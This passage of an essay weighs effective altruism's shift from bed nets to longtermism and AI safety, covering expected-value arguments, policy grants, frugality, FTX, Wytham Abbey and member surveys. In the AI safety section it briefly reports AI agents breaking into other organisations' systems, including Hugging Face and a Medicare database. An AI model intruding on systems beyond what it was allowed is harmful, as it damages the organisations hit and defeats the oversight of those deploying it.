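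Karnofsky asked Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, to work out how large the discount should be. Suppose a donor knows from experience that the benefits of most gifts are near zero, with a standard deviation of 1 unit. Someone then estimates that a particular gift would do 10 units of good. The donor should expect:

estimate ÷ (1 + standard error²)

If an estimate of 10 units has a standard error of 1 unit, the donor should expect 10 ÷ 2, or 5 units. If the standard error is 10 units, the donor should expect 10 ÷ 101, or about 0.1 units. On this model, an extravagant guess deserves less weight than a modest one, so the donor should expect only about 0.001 units from a claim of 1,000 units with a standard error of 1,000.

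A longtermist can object to the donor's starting assumption. The formula uses a bell curve, which makes enormous effects almost impossible, but a few people in history may have had them. Karnofsky admitted that it is hard to choose a starting point for charities. A website that ranks beers can assume that each new one is average, but nobody knows how much good the average donation does, or even which donations to compare. The formula therefore cannot show that nets are better than AI safety, but it does show that nobody should take the trillion lives literally and that any sensible discount would depend on judgement.

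### Cluelessness about the distant future

Another objection is that people are clueless about the distant effects of what they do. Even a trip to the shops can change when a couple conceive a child, and so change who is alive centuries later. Greaves and MacAskill reply that such accidental effects are as likely to be good as bad, so they cancel out. AI safety research is different because it is designed to make AI safer, and they think that seeing it as equally likely to backfire or succeed is too pessimistic.

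If that belief is correct, though, their calculation becomes alarming. Davis's complaint that some safety research has made AI more capable suggests how it could be correct. If $1 billion prevented one catastrophe in a hundred but increased the risk of others by slightly more, the expected loss would be enormous because there could be so many future people. A mistake with malaria nets usually means only that fewer children benefit.

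People may also overlook the considerations that matter most. Greaves and MacAskill imagine medieval longtermists who don't know the benefits science will bring and try to improve the future by spreading Christianity, perhaps by force. They reply that people can only act on what they know, and can allow for possibilities they have not thought of. Their reply may show that the medieval longtermists were rational. But a donor who wants reliable results also cares whether the money helped, and by modern standards the medieval longtermists' efforts would have done great harm.

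Greaves and MacAskill suggest that a donor who doubts the current options could fund research into what would help the future, or invest the money until a better opportunity appears. Such research might reduce the uncertainty, but people would still have to act on the findings wisely, possibly long after the donor had died.

### Tiny probabilities

Even a donor who accepts every figure may not want to bet on such small chances. Greaves and MacAskill compare saving a thousand people for certain with a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a million people on average, a thousand times as many as the certain option, but someone who takes it will almost certainly save no one and let the thousand die. Greaves and MacAskill call this objection one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail.

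They answer that refusing such gambles also leads to strange conclusions. Nick Beckstead, who had written a thesis on the far future, and the philosopher Teruji Thomas describe a series of bets that starts with a guaranteed benefit. Compared with the one before, each bet offers a slightly smaller chance of a much larger prize. Someone who accepts every step ends up with a tiny chance of an enormous prize. To avoid this, they must at some point refuse to accept even a slightly lower chance of winning in exchange for a larger prize, however large it is.

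Greaves and MacAskill also point out that people take sensible precautions against small risks. Cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, but nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet. In their example, spending $1 billion on AI safety reduces the risk of catastrophe by about one in 100,000, which is ten times the risk of dying on that ride.

This is a good answer for a government or a large foundation, but someone who gives $10,000 would reduce the risk by only one in ten billion. The same gift would pay for enough bed nets to save two or three people, on average. Greaves and MacAskill admit that the case is less clear for individuals, who made up most of the early movement.

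### Thorstad's corrections

David Thorstad was a researcher at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, which also published Greaves and MacAskill's paper. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), he argues that correcting common errors greatly reduces the estimated value of preventing extinction, perhaps enough to undermine the case for it.

One mistake is to ignore background risk, the danger that something else will wipe out humanity later. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% in every century. If humanity survives this century, it can expect to last about five centuries, counting this one. At ten billion people a century, that is 50 billion lives, one two-thousandth of Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate. With their other inputs unchanged, $100 spent on AI safety would save 0.05 lives, twice as many as $100 spent on bed nets. Settling other planets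 would not help much if the risk stayed at 20%, since humanity would have about two chances in ten billion of surviving for a hundred centuries.

Thorstad argues in *High Risk, Low Reward* that the more dangerous people think the coming centuries will be, the less they should expect humanity to gain by surviving this one. This is a problem for people who want to stress how dangerous the present is.

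A related mistake is to confuse the risk in one period with the total risk over all of history. A grant made now mainly affects the next few decades, but humanity would have to survive every later period too. To have even a 1% chance of lasting a million years, it would need to keep average risk below about 0.05% a century.

The third mistake is to neglect how populations grow and shrink. Estimates of the number of future people often assume that humanity will fill whatever space it has. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge in a note that people in richer societies have fewer children and that some researchers expect the population to decline after about 2100.

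Longtermists can reply that the present may be unusually dangerous and that humanity will be much safer if it survives this period. If there is a 1% chance that this is true and that 10¹⁴ people will live after us, AI safety work would still save one life per $100 on average, forty times as many per dollar as bed nets. Thorstad's corrections therefore do not settle the matter. But this reply adds another guess to the calculation, and nobody alive today will find out whether it is right.

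### Hits-based giving

Funders who practise hits-based giving accept that most of their projects may fail. Suppose a foundation funds ten projects at $1 million each. Nine achieve nothing, but the tenth does as much good as $50 million spent on bed nets. The foundation has then done five times as much good as it would have by spending its $10 million on nets.

When Karnofsky defended this approach for Open Philanthropy in 2016, he said that its principles were "very different" from those behind GiveWell, and that a funder might sometimes support ideas that contradicted conventional wisdom or some experts. This was a clear and open departure from the preference he had stated in 2011, at least for part of the movement's money. Coefficient Giving now has no built-in preference for safe or risky grants. Its staff expect some grants to achieve nothing, many to do about as well as predicted, and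 a few to produce a disproportionate share of the benefit.

The approach works only if funders can tell which projects succeeded. The movement's donors helped pay for the final trial of a cheap malaria vaccine, and researchers could count how many vaccinated children fell ill. Preventing a catastrophe leaves no such record, because a funder who backed ten useless AI projects would see the same outcome as one who backed the project that prevented it. Funders can check whether other researchers use a safety method or whether a government adopts a rule, but these successes matter only if they make a catastrophe less likely.

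### Two changes that critics confuse

The change in who benefits is separate from the change in the kind of evidence donors accept. The table gives examples of each combination.

| | Supported by trials | Supported mainly by judgement |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps today's poor** | Malaria nets, vitamin A, payments for vaccination | Lead-paint rules, pesticide bans, campaigns for more foreign aid, advice to governments |
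| **Helps future people** | Almost nothing, though trials can test parts of a plan, such as whether lamps that kill airborne germs reduce infections | AI safety research, AI policy, much of the work against pandemics |

A donor who moves from funding bed nets to funding work on lead-paint rules is still helping the poor but relies less on trials. Moving from bed nets to AI safety research usually changes both who the donor is trying to help and how much the donor relies on trials. Critics who care mainly about evidence should therefore be uneasy about some grants for the poor, while critics who care mainly about the poor should welcome those grants if they are likely enough to work.

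GiveWell has itself moved in this direction. Its grants in 2025 included some to "promote policy change", according to GiveWell.

### Policy grants for the poor

A national rule against lead paint protects everyone at once, so researchers cannot easily compare protected people with similar unprotected people. They can still test the paint on sale before and after the rule, or count deaths from poisoning before and after a government bans a dangerous pesticide. These comparisons are weaker evidence than a trial because other things may have changed at the same time, but they can reveal when a policy has failed completely.

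The policy results that Coefficient Giving reported for 2025 vary greatly in how close they come to showing that anyone's life improved. The best evidence is that people in Bangladesh had measurably less lead in their blood after the action against contaminated turmeric. Coefficient Giving is now paying a team at Stanford to look for contaminated spices in other countries, and its Lead Exposure Action Fund has raised more than $100 million. The number of deaths from lead is less certain. The funder's staff put it at about a million a year in 2025, but cited an estimate of 3.5 million in 2026.

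Another grant helped lower the price of a six-month treatment for drug-resistant tuberculosis from $400 to $310. Anyone can check the price, though it takes more work to find out how many additional patients received treatment.

The effects of other campaigns are harder to establish. Ghana passed an air quality law in 2025, after grants paid for pollution monitors there. Coefficient Giving's staff believe such grants helped bring about laws or plans in at least three African countries. But Ghana might have passed its law without the grants, and the law will reduce pollution only if it is enforced.

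Campaigns for foreign aid involve even larger sums and smaller chances. A group that Coefficient Giving supports helped to organise 95 charities, which asked the European Commission to increase its planned spending abroad for 2028 to 2034 from €110 billion to €200 billion. The Commission put the larger figure in its draft budget. If the campaign raised the chance of the €90 billion increase by even 0.1 percentage points, it was worth €90 million in expected aid. This resembles the longtermist calculation, because a small chance multiplied by a large sum makes a grant look excellent. But the possible benefit is limited to a known sum, and in a few years anyone will be able to check whether the increase happened.

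Even when an outcome improves, people may not know who caused the improvement. GiveWell faced this problem when it looked back at a grant to Results for Development, which helped Tanzania's government supply amoxicillin, an antibiotic for children with pneumonia. The share of health facilities with the drug in stock rose from about 50% in 2017 to 90% in 2022. The government had wanted to increase the supply anyway, so GiveWell's staff compared amoxicillin with medicines that the grant did not cover. Those became more widely available too, but more slowly. Officials also said that the charity had improved the government's method for predicting how much amoxicillin it would need. GiveWell's staff concluded that the grant had probably been about as good as they had expected, but they were less sure of this than they were about bed nets.

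Some development economists argue that donors should try to promote economic growth, because it has lifted far more people out of poverty than charity has. Suppose a country has 50 million people with an average income of $1,000. A reform that made its economy just 0.1% larger would add $50 million a year. If $5 million of research and advice had a 10% chance of producing that reform, and its effects lasted for 20 years, the expected gain would be $100 million, or 20 times the cost. If the chance were only 1%, the gain would be twice the cost. Some of the gain would go to people who were already well off, so it would do less good than the same amount of cash given to the poorest.

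The argument is strong as a reason to care about growth but weaker as advice to donors, because China's growth does not show that a foundation could have caused it. Coefficient Giving started a Global Growth Fund in 2025 to pay for research, policy advice and businesses in poorer countries, but the fund is too new to test the argument. Such grants do address Crary's complaint that the movement prefers quick, measurable results to political change, but making them means relaxing the standard of evidence that other critics want the movement to restore.

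### Whether AI safety is still neglected and tractable

Davis and Singer are mostly discussing different parts of the longtermist calculation, although they seem to disagree about AI safety. Davis questions how much good another grant could do, arguing in Jacobin that the field has plenty of money and no reliable technical plan. In the reply that Jamil posted, Singer mainly defends the early warnings of danger, saying that the movement "has been right for some time about AI".

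AI safety is less neglected than it was in 2021, when Greaves and MacAskill wrote that neglect was "crucial" to their argument. Only one major foundation then made AI risks a key focus, and it spent less than $30 million a year on them. That foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, expects to commit more than 30 times as much in 2026. Greaves and MacAskill also expected funders to choose the best projects first, so if the first $1 billion prevented 1% of catastrophes, the next $1 billion would probably prevent fewer.

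The field may still need more money. Greaves and MacAskill were unsure whether their argument would hold if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the long-term future, but that would be more than $10 trillion a year, far more than is spent on AI safety.

Singer's evidence is that AI agents have recently broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Australia's Medicare database, and Anthropic's agents broke into other systems. Effective altruists had correctly warned about a decade earlier that AI might not follow people's wishes, but this was a fairly modest prediction. The break-ins make it more believable that AI could kill everyone, but they don't show how likely that is.

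Davis could accept all of this, because he does not dispute that AI safety is important. The break-ins support his point about tractability, since they happened after years of safety research, some of it at the companies whose agents broke in. But nobody knows how many more break-ins there would have been without that research.

Their disagreement matters even to donors who care only about the eight billion people now alive. At $4,000 a life, $1 billion spent on nets would save 250,000 people. If the chance that AI will kill everyone is 0.1%, the same sum spent on AI safety would have to eliminate about 3% of that risk to save as many people on average. If the chance is 10%, eliminating about 0.03% of it would be enough. Singer gives donors a reason to raise their estimate of the danger, and so to accept a smaller chance of success.

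Because of the break-ins, researchers have real failures to study and can test whether a safety method makes agents less likely to break into other systems. Funders can then stop paying for methods that fail. That would bring some AI safety grants closer to GiveWell's way of working, although a method that restrains today's agents might not work on more powerful ones. The break-ins still do not show whether another $1 billion would prevent 3% of catastrophes, 0.03% or none.

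## Personal sacrifice, frugality and spending on the movement itself

The first effective altruists lived cheaply so they could give more away. By 2022 the movement's organisations were flying students to conferences, and one organisation had bought a manor house outside Oxford. Critics who accuse the movement of serving itself often have this contrast in mind.

### The early givers

Toby Ord was 30 and in his first year as an Oxford researcher, on a salary of $50,000, when he promised to give away a tenth of his pay and everything he earned above about $33,000. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that his student years had been "immensely enjoyable" without being extravagant (*Oxford academic sticks with student lifestyle to enable giving*). He calculated that giving £1 million over his career could add 500,000 years of healthy life for some of the world's poorest people (Philanthropy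 Impact, *Academic leads 'giving revolution' by pledging £1m of future earnings to charity*). That works out at £2 per year of healthy life, which now looks very optimistic, since Coefficient Giving will pay up to $100. By January 2013 he was living on £18,000 and giving away a third of his income (Gill 2013, *The man who gives away a third of his income*).

A cap like Ord's takes far more from a high earner than a percentage pledge does. If Ord's pay had doubled to $100,000, the cap alone would have taken $67,000 of it, ignoring tax, compared with $10,000 under the 10% Pledge.

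Julia Wise and Jeff Kaufman, who married in 2009, chose to give away a large percentage of their income. In Bolder Giving's *Julia Wise and Jeff Kaufman*, Wise explained that she asked herself how much to keep rather than how much to give. They rented a room from Kaufman's parents, and each had an allowance of $27 a week for clothes, phone, books and holidays. In *Still donating half*, Wise (2024) recalls that they missed their first target of giving half because they had forgotten about taxes. Kaufman's *Donations* lists the gifts they have made since 2003, and these years are a selection from that list.

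| Year | Income | Given | Share | Where it went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $86,000 | $27,809 | 32% | Oxfam America |
| 2012 | $102,000 | $49,934 | 49% | About half to health charities, half to Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours |
| 2021 | $782,000 | $400,000 | 51% | Half to GiveWell, half to a fund for building the movement |
| 2025 | $176,400 | $142,484 | 81% | 7% to GiveWell, the rest to groups working mainly on AI policy |

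In 2012, two of the movement's most frugal members were already spending half their donations on the movement itself. They hoped each dollar would bring in several more for other causes.

As a graduate student, William MacAskill would order a glass of water in the pub and refill it with weak lager from a corner shop. *The Reluctant Prophet of Effective Altruism, & The Case for Longtermism* (2022) describes him living on about £26,000 a year and giving away the rest, in a shared house where buckets caught a leak from the bathroom upstairs. Torres has since disputed how modestly he lived. The Centre for Effective Altruism's first office, in 2013, was a badly lit basement beneath an estate agent's. About a dozen people worked there. Starting salaries were £15,000, and lunch each day was cheap baguettes and hummus. MacAskill had lent the Centre his life savings of £7,000 to pay its staff.

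### What the sacrifice was meant to do

The most obvious purpose of frugality was to free up money for people who needed it more. When the movement had little money, saving a few thousand dollars mattered, and a $10,000 gift from Wise was one of the Centre's first major donations.

Many members also thought they had a duty to give. Singer's argument about the drowning child sets no obvious limit on how much, and Wenar (2024), in *Deaths of EA*, complains that its logic "ratchets toward extreme sacrifice", with some people giving away almost all their money and even a kidney. MacAskill, Mogensen and Ord (2018), in *Giving isn't demanding*, argued for a much weaker principle, that most middle-class people in rich countries ought to use at least 10% of their income to improve other people's lives effectively. They thought nobody could reject this principle as too demanding, because it requires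 so little.

However, the share of income or wealth that people give away is a poor measure of what they give up. Someone who earns $30,000 and gives a tenth has $27,000 left and may have to go without things that matter. Wise and Kaufman could have given a tenth in 2021 and kept $704,000. The Anthropic founders who have pledged 80% of their shares would still have billions of dollars each after giving them away.

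Frugality also signalled sincerity, because it was hard to fake. Someone who lived on rice and beans to help children with malaria valued the good the money did, while someone pretending to care would have made the same sacrifice only for the reputation. In 2013 that reputation brought very little, and a £15,000 job in a basement was not enough to justify years of pretending.

### Duty or enthusiasm

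Some of the movement's founders never thought of their work as a sacrifice. In August 2013 Karnofsky wrote in GiveWell's *Excited altruism* that he and Hassenfeld had made "no sacrifice whatsoever" by leaving finance. They found their new work more interesting, and the pay cuts had hardly changed how they lived. He hoped people would come to effective altruism out of excitement rather than guilt.

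A reader asked Karnofsky what he would do if he woke up with a passion for working in a soup kitchen and little for GiveWell. Karnofsky replied that it would be a tough decision and that he might well choose the soup kitchen. Singer argued that the decision would be easy if excitement were all that mattered, so reason must be playing a part. Nate Soares, of Yudkowsky's institute MIRI, thought that guilt motivates people badly, but also that it "rings false" to talk of an "exciting opportunity" when lives are at stake.

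The EA Forum's *Excited vs. obligatory altruism*, which recounts this exchange, also reports an informal Facebook poll from 2015. Of 68 respondents, 57% saw effective altruism mainly as an obligation and 43% mainly as an opportunity. The sample was small and self-selected, but the result suggests that members were already divided when the movement had much less money.

The sense of duty hurt some of the people who felt it most. One formerly devoted member described wanting to help, then needing to help, then living only to help, and then wanting to die, before helping became one part of a fuller life. *EA is bad for mental health* argues that such cases have systemic causes, some of which cannot be removed without changing the philosophy. Wise remembers feeling far more anguish per dollar when she gave to charity as a teenager than she did later, when she was giving much more.

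These personal accounts cannot show whether effective altruists suffer more than similar people outside the movement. The movement may attract people who already feel guilty. *The missing mood about EA guilt* suggests that many members had long felt a drive to save strangers, and experienced the movement's ideas as "a commandment from God". Advice to treat altruism as a free choice may not comfort them much. *Altruistic perfectionism, burnout, and moral demandingness* recommends practical limits instead, such as a cap on donations, and points out that extreme sacrifice can discourage other people from giving at all.

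The risk of burnout gave even strict maximisers a reason to sacrifice less. A member who gives away every spare pound and quits after three years will probably do less good than one who gives a tenth of their income for forty years.

### When time became worth more than savings

By 2022 the movement's largest prospective donor was Sam Bankman-Fried, with an estimated fortune of $24 billion. MacAskill calculated that spending only the annual return on the movement's expected funds would mean giving away about $2 billion a year. Grantmakers could not find enough good projects at that scale, especially in AI safety and pandemic prevention, where few organisations existed. If money was plentiful and skilled people were scarce, it also made sense to spend money to save those people's time.

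Brobin (2025) argues for thrift in *EAs Should Promote Frugality More* and gives the example of people who cut their own hair, which saves them about $30 every eight weeks. Over fifty years that is 325 haircuts and $9,750, enough to save about two lives if malaria nets save one for every $4,100.

Suppose, though, that each haircut at home takes an hour longer than a visit to the barber, and that a member could spend that hour earning $100 to give away. Over 325 haircuts she would earn $32,500, enough to save about eight lives, so she should go to the barber. If she could earn only $20 an hour, she would earn $6,500 and should cut her own hair. The break-even point is $30 an hour.

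The example works only if the hour is spent working. Most people on a salary earn nothing extra for a free evening, and someone who takes a taxi and then watches television has paid only for convenience. The example is also harder to apply to people who do good directly through their work. A researcher who values her time at $500 an hour can justify a cleaner, a better hotel and a faster flight, but nobody can check the $500, and she benefits from setting it high.

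Kaufman's career still supports the reasoning. In a reply to Brobin, he recalled that in 2010, when he was writing about living frugally, he earned the equivalent of $106,000 in today's money. After a friend suggested applying to Google, he made $301,000 in his first full year there. The extra $195,000 was far more than a lifetime of haircuts would cost. He also regretted that he and Wise had waited to meet other members in Britain until 2014, when they could combine the trip with a family wedding.

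But he credited frugality with allowing him to leave Google in 2022 for a non-profit project on detecting new pandemics. The couple had not let their spending grow with their income, so he could make the move even though their income fell to about a fifth of its peak.

### The spending of 2021 and 2022

The new money changed what it was like to join the movement. George Rosenfeld, a member who knew the student groups well, remembered early meetings at which people felt uncomfortable eating in restaurants because of what that money could do elsewhere. By 2022 some groups paid for weekly restaurant dinners, and organisers could fly free to conferences, go on all-expenses-paid retreats and join a visitor programme in the Bahamas.

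Spending on politics grew too. MIT Technology Review reports that a committee Bankman-Fried set up spent $11 million supporting Carrick Flynn's campaign for Congress in Oregon, and that one voter there called him "Mr. Creepy Funds". Wise and Kaufman gave Flynn $5,800 and got $3,219.52 back after he lost.

Rosenfeld thought that most of the spending on members was probably worthwhile, but in 2022 he warned his fellow members that it looked wasteful and self-serving and would distort people's judgement. By then he was answering more objections to the spending, some from committed members, than to the movement's ideas. A student who can get free travel and paid work by running a longtermist group has little reason to look for flaws in longtermism. Rosenfeld knew organisers who were drawn by the money without being convinced, and had heard people wonder, perhaps jokingly, whether to pretend to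 be effective altruists for a free trip. He reminded members that every $5,000 spent on a speculative project could have saved a life, and suggested cheaper hotels, earlier bookings and published estimates of what retreats achieve.

Several members saw it differently. One said the movement's old reluctance to spend had made its members look less serious, as though they were performing altruism without working out what it required. Someone who hired staff heard more candidates ask why such important work paid so little than why it paid so much. Another member feared that rich funders would attract people willing to deceive them and that newcomers' motives would become impossible to judge, and considered this worse than biased thinking.

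MacAskill answered these worries the same spring with a call for "judicious ambition". He missed the movement's frugal early days and admitted that extravagance could drive away dedicated people. He asked whether the movement was adapting to new circumstances or undergoing value drift. He argued that members should do whatever had the most impact, even if frugality felt more fitting, and that spending too timidly was probably the greater danger.

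MacAskill supported this with a calculation. A retreat that costs $200 per student pays for itself if it has more than a one in 500,000 chance of inspiring a given student to earn and donate $100 million. He thought the true chance was far higher. But on the same assumptions, a retreat that costs $20,000 per student would need only a one in 5,000 chance, which an enthusiastic organiser could easily claim. The calculation can justify almost any expense, so it is little use for deciding which ones to refuse. MacAskill saw part of this problem, and wrote that organisers should take the cheaper option if it worked as well.

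### The collapse of FTX

The evidence for such large returns came mostly from Bankman-Fried's fortune. MacAskill estimated that the movement had spent about $200 million and raised over $30 billion, most of it Bankman-Fried's. He wrote that even if Bankman-Fried were the only one of Giving What We Can's 7,000 members to give anything, the average pledge would have been worth $2 million. After FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, the average pledge was worth close to zero on the same assumption. MacAskill had mentioned that FTX might crash, but had also said he did not regard its growth as an extreme fluke.

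The collapse also exposed a weakness in frugality as a signal. Bankman-Fried, who was later sentenced to 25 years in prison, was a vegan who drove a Toyota Corolla, and MacAskill had held this up as the right example for a prominent person to set. But driving a cheap car is little sacrifice for a billionaire, and a reputation for modesty is valuable to someone who wants customers to trust him with their savings. Wise's weekly allowance had been a much better signal because she had little else to spend.

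In Britain, the Charity Commission investigated Effective Ventures, the charity that housed many of the movement's projects. The commission found weaknesses in how the charity was run, but concluded in May 2024 that the trustees had tried to correct them as early as they could.

Once money was short again, the reasoning that had justified spending should have led people to be thrifty, and in some cases it did. Wise and Kaufman had planned to cut their giving to 30% or even 10% of their income when Kaufman took the lower-paid job. After the collapse, they decided to keep giving half and draw on their savings. Wise, who worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, kept her salary below what it offered because she considered the Centre one of the projects most worth funding.

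### Wytham Abbey

The purchase that people remember best is Wytham Abbey, a fifteenth-century manor house near Oxford, which was not bought with FTX's money. Civil Society's *£15m Oxford property purchase not funded by failed crypto platform, says charity* reports that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) granted Effective Ventures £17 million in December 2021 to buy, renovate and run the house. Effective Ventures bought it the following April for a little under £15 million. News of the purchase spread in December 2022, a month after FTX failed, and many members learned of it from a critical post by Torres.

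Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had proposed the project, wanted a place where researchers could think together for days without having to organise anything. His model was Oberwolfach, a mathematics centre in Germany where he had attended the best workshops of his doctorate. He had visited two cheaper houses, at about £6 million and £9 million, but both needed renovations that would have cost millions and probably taken years. He expected the abbey to cost roughly as much as renting venues, and said the experiment was cheaper than it looked because the charity would still own the building.

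A commenter on *Announcement on the future of Wytham Abbey* used the rule of thumb that owning a property costs about 5% of its price each year. For the abbey, that is £750,000 a year, or £37,500 per event if it hosted twenty a year. The same commenter guessed that lodging 25 people in Oxford for four nights might cost $20,000. On these figures, the abbey would have had to host nearly one event a week to match the price of renting. The case for buying it therefore depended on the events being better than they would have been elsewhere, or on some of them not happening otherwise.

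In 2024, Effective Ventures decided to sell the property at Open Philanthropy's request. The staff member who had evaluated the project said that its benefits no longer justified its running costs by the funder's standards, though it would have met them comfortably before FTX collapsed. Bad publicity was among the top ten reasons but not the top three. Habryka suspected that it had mattered more, and argued that a movement devoted to doing good should not give up useful projects to protect its image. Alexander Berger wished he had objected to the grant at the start, because an "effective altruist castle" had become a symbol of hypocrisy and had hurt people who had no part in the decision.

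The sale was completed on 11 November 2025, for £5.95 million, according to Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026). The charity had kept the asset, as Cotton-Barratt said it would, but it had lost about £9 million (roughly $12 million) in value. That would have bought enough malaria nets to save nearly 3,000 lives. Waiting for a better price might have reduced the loss, but would have tied up the money for longer.

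The abbey does worst on the value drift test of who benefits, because the people who approved of it belonged to the circle that would use it. It does better on the test of reversal, because the funder had said from the beginning that it would reconsider if the abbey proved less cost-effective than the alternatives, and it did so at a considerable loss.

### The renewed case for frugality

The day after the sale, Brobin called on effective altruists to promote thrift again. He had found almost nothing on the movement's main websites about saving money. He argued that thrift frees money for donations and that savings let people take risks, such as leaving a job to start a project. He acknowledged that money-saving habits can take up time and that people who move somewhere cheaper may lose touch with others in their field.

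One member moved to Texas, where she could have a three-bedroom house on the water for about what she paid for a 300-square-foot basement in one of the movement's main cities. She gave more as a result, but she fell out of touch and missed major projects she could have helped with. She eventually decided that moving back was worth the cost.

Readers responded to Brobin in a friendly but cautious way. Kaufman thought the movement should probably be "moderately more frugal", while watching for burnout and trying not to put people off. Another reader, Nick Laing, said he had stopped raising the subject because any hint of frugality drew more disagreement than agreement. Someone wondered whether the Mohists of ancient China had declined because their insistence on frugality lost them elite support.

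The 10% Pledge, which never required anyone to live like a student, has survived this change of mood. A few members give far more than a tenth. Wise and Kaufman gave away 81% of their income in 2025 because they believe the next few years will determine whether powerful AI turns out well, and because they expect newly rich donors to take over later. They could afford to, as rising share prices increased their net worth by 18% after inflation that year.

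### Values or style

Whether the decline of frugality counts as value drift depends on why members were frugal. Someone who lived cheaply only to have more money to give can pay a cleaner in order to work longer and still be pursuing the same goal. But for a member who thought it wrong to enjoy luxuries while children die of preventable diseases, the change gives up part of the goal. The movement never agreed that enjoying such luxuries is wrong. Karnofsky rejected that view in 2013, and MacAskill's definition of effective altruism includes no duty to make sacrifices.

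Spending donated money on members is harder to excuse than spending one's own. A programmer who gives away a tenth of her income and buys a nice car with the rest has kept her promise. An organiser who books an expensive hotel for a retreat is spending money that someone gave to help others, and also stays there. Rosenfeld complained about this kind of spending. People who joined the movement in 2012 expected to give money, but by 2022 a student could reasonably expect to receive it.

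Personal sacrifice is also a weak sign of whether the poor are better off. Wise and Kaufman gave up a much larger share of their income in 2025 than in 2009, but they gave about $10,500 to GiveWell in 2025, compared with $27,809 to Oxfam in 2009.

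## Whether members changed their minds or were replaced

Many effective altruists changed their minds. By 2019, about a quarter of respondents to the movement's survey had put global poverty first when they joined but no longer did. Others already cared most about AI or the long-term future when they joined. An unknown number of people who preferred the older causes have left, and surveys rarely reach them.

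### What members put first

Effective altruists have surveyed one another since 2014, when *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists* (Hurford, Reese and colleagues) let people tick every cause they supported. Later surveys asked people to grade each cause on a scale from deserving no resources to being the top priority. On this scale, *EA Survey 2017 Series Cause Area Preferences* (McCormick, 2017) still found poverty far ahead. Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization* added a question that made people choose one broad area. *EA Survey Cause Prioritization* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) found that AI had nearly caught up with poverty by 2022, and *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* (Pedersen and Moss, 2025) found that the two were level by 2024.

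| Year | Respondents | Global poverty | AI and the long-term future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 813 | 579 people supported it | 332 supported work on AI risk, and 441 supported at least one long-term cause |
| 2017 | About 1,470 | 41% called it the top priority | 16% called AI the top priority |
| 2019 | About 1,900 | 62% called it a top or near-top priority | 41% chose the long-term future when they could pick only one area |
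| 2022 | About 3,000 | 21% gave their highest rating only to poverty or another near-term human cause | 38% gave it only to a long-term cause |
| 2024 | About 1,850 | 30% called it the top priority | 35% called AI the top priority |

Poverty also ranked first in 2015, 2018 and 2020, although *EA Survey 2020* (Moss and Schmiess, 2021) found that its average rating had fallen steadily since 2015. The questions changed too often for an exact comparison across all the years, but those of 2017 and 2024 were similar. Between those two years, the share of respondents who called poverty the top priority fell by about a quarter, while the share who chose AI more than doubled. Opposition to AI work had already fallen by 2017, when 6% of respondents thought it should get no resources, compared with about 16% in the first two surveys.

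The shift since 2014 may be larger than the surveys suggest. The organisers of the first survey shared it on LessWrong, where many people worried about AI, but not on the websites of GiveWell or Giving What We Can. They warned that they had probably reached too many LessWrong readers, so the survey may have overestimated early support for AI work.

In the 2019 survey, poverty was the most popular single cause, but the long-term future got the most votes when people had to choose one broad area. The list of single causes had separate entries for AI, pandemics and nuclear war, which split the long-term vote. A critic and a defender could therefore both have quoted the survey accurately to support opposite conclusions.

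Members still support helping the poor. In 2024, the average survey respondent wanted to give about 37% of the movement's resources to near-term work for people, 35% to long-term causes and 24% to animals.

### Committed and casual members

The surveys also ask people how engaged they are with the movement. In 2022, 47% of highly engaged respondents gave their highest rating only to a long-term cause, and 13% only to a near-term one. Among less engaged respondents, the figures were 26% and 31%. In 2024, the highly engaged wanted 39% of resources to go to long-term causes and 30% to near-term work for people, while the less engaged wanted 30% and 46%.

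If people who are sceptical of longtermism leave effective altruism, the remaining members will be more longtermist on average, even if nobody has come round to it by learning more. A commenter on *EA Survey 2020* reported knowing many people who had lost interest in the movement partly because they thought it had replaced concrete help with speculation. Moss agreed that such departures could explain part of the pattern. In the 2019 survey, disagreement about causes was the second most common reason people gave for having become less interested in effective altruism.

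The measure of engagement may favour people who work on AI. Its top level corresponds roughly to staff at the movement's organisations and leaders of its groups. A nurse who works for an ordinary malaria charity and gives away a tenth of her income may be just as committed, but would probably rate herself lower. One reader of Elsey and Moss raised this problem and added that advocates of global health had historically not been invited to the Leaders Forum, a meeting of the movement's senior figures. In 2019 those leaders wanted a larger share of resources for AI, and a smaller share for global health, than ordinary members did in 2023.

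The mix of respondents has changed too. Highly engaged people made up 44% of the sample in 2019 and 55% in 2022. If they had always wanted about nine percentage points more for long-term causes than other respondents did, as in 2024, their larger share would have raised the average by only about one point (0.11 × 9.2). Support for AI also rose among both highly engaged and other respondents during those years, so the changing mix explains little of its rise.

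### People who changed their minds

The best evidence of persuasion comes from following the same people over time. *Have EA Priorities Changed Over Time* (Hurford and Barnett, 2017) matched 184 people who had answered both the 2015 and 2017 surveys. Of these, 36 came to see AI as a top or near-top priority, and 7 stopped seeing it that way. Nine people came to rate poverty that highly, and 17 stopped. At least 19 of the 36 who took up AI therefore did not stop rating poverty that highly. However, 35 people stopped calling poverty the top priority, while only 11 started to.

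New recruits were not responsible for AI's gains in this period. In the 2017 survey, people who had joined in 2014 or later favoured work on poverty more, and AI less, than those who had joined earlier. They shifted the average towards poverty while earlier members moved away from it. However, newcomers in the 2015 survey had been less supportive of work on poverty than longer-standing members, so recruits from different years may have had different interests.

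When Rethink Charity asked in 2019, 42% of the 1,944 people who answered said they now prioritised a different cause from the one they had favoured when they first got involved. Of the 784 switchers who named their original cause, 57% had started with global poverty and 11% with climate change. If the other switchers were similar, about 24% of all respondents (0.42 × 0.57) had moved away from poverty.

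Slightly more than half of the switchers chose the long-term future when they could pick only one area. Few people moved in the other direction, and 84% of those who chose poverty had never switched. But 45% of those who chose the long-term future had never switched either. So persuasion accounts for a little over half of the long-term future's support in 2019, and most of the rest came from people who had probably favoured it from the start.

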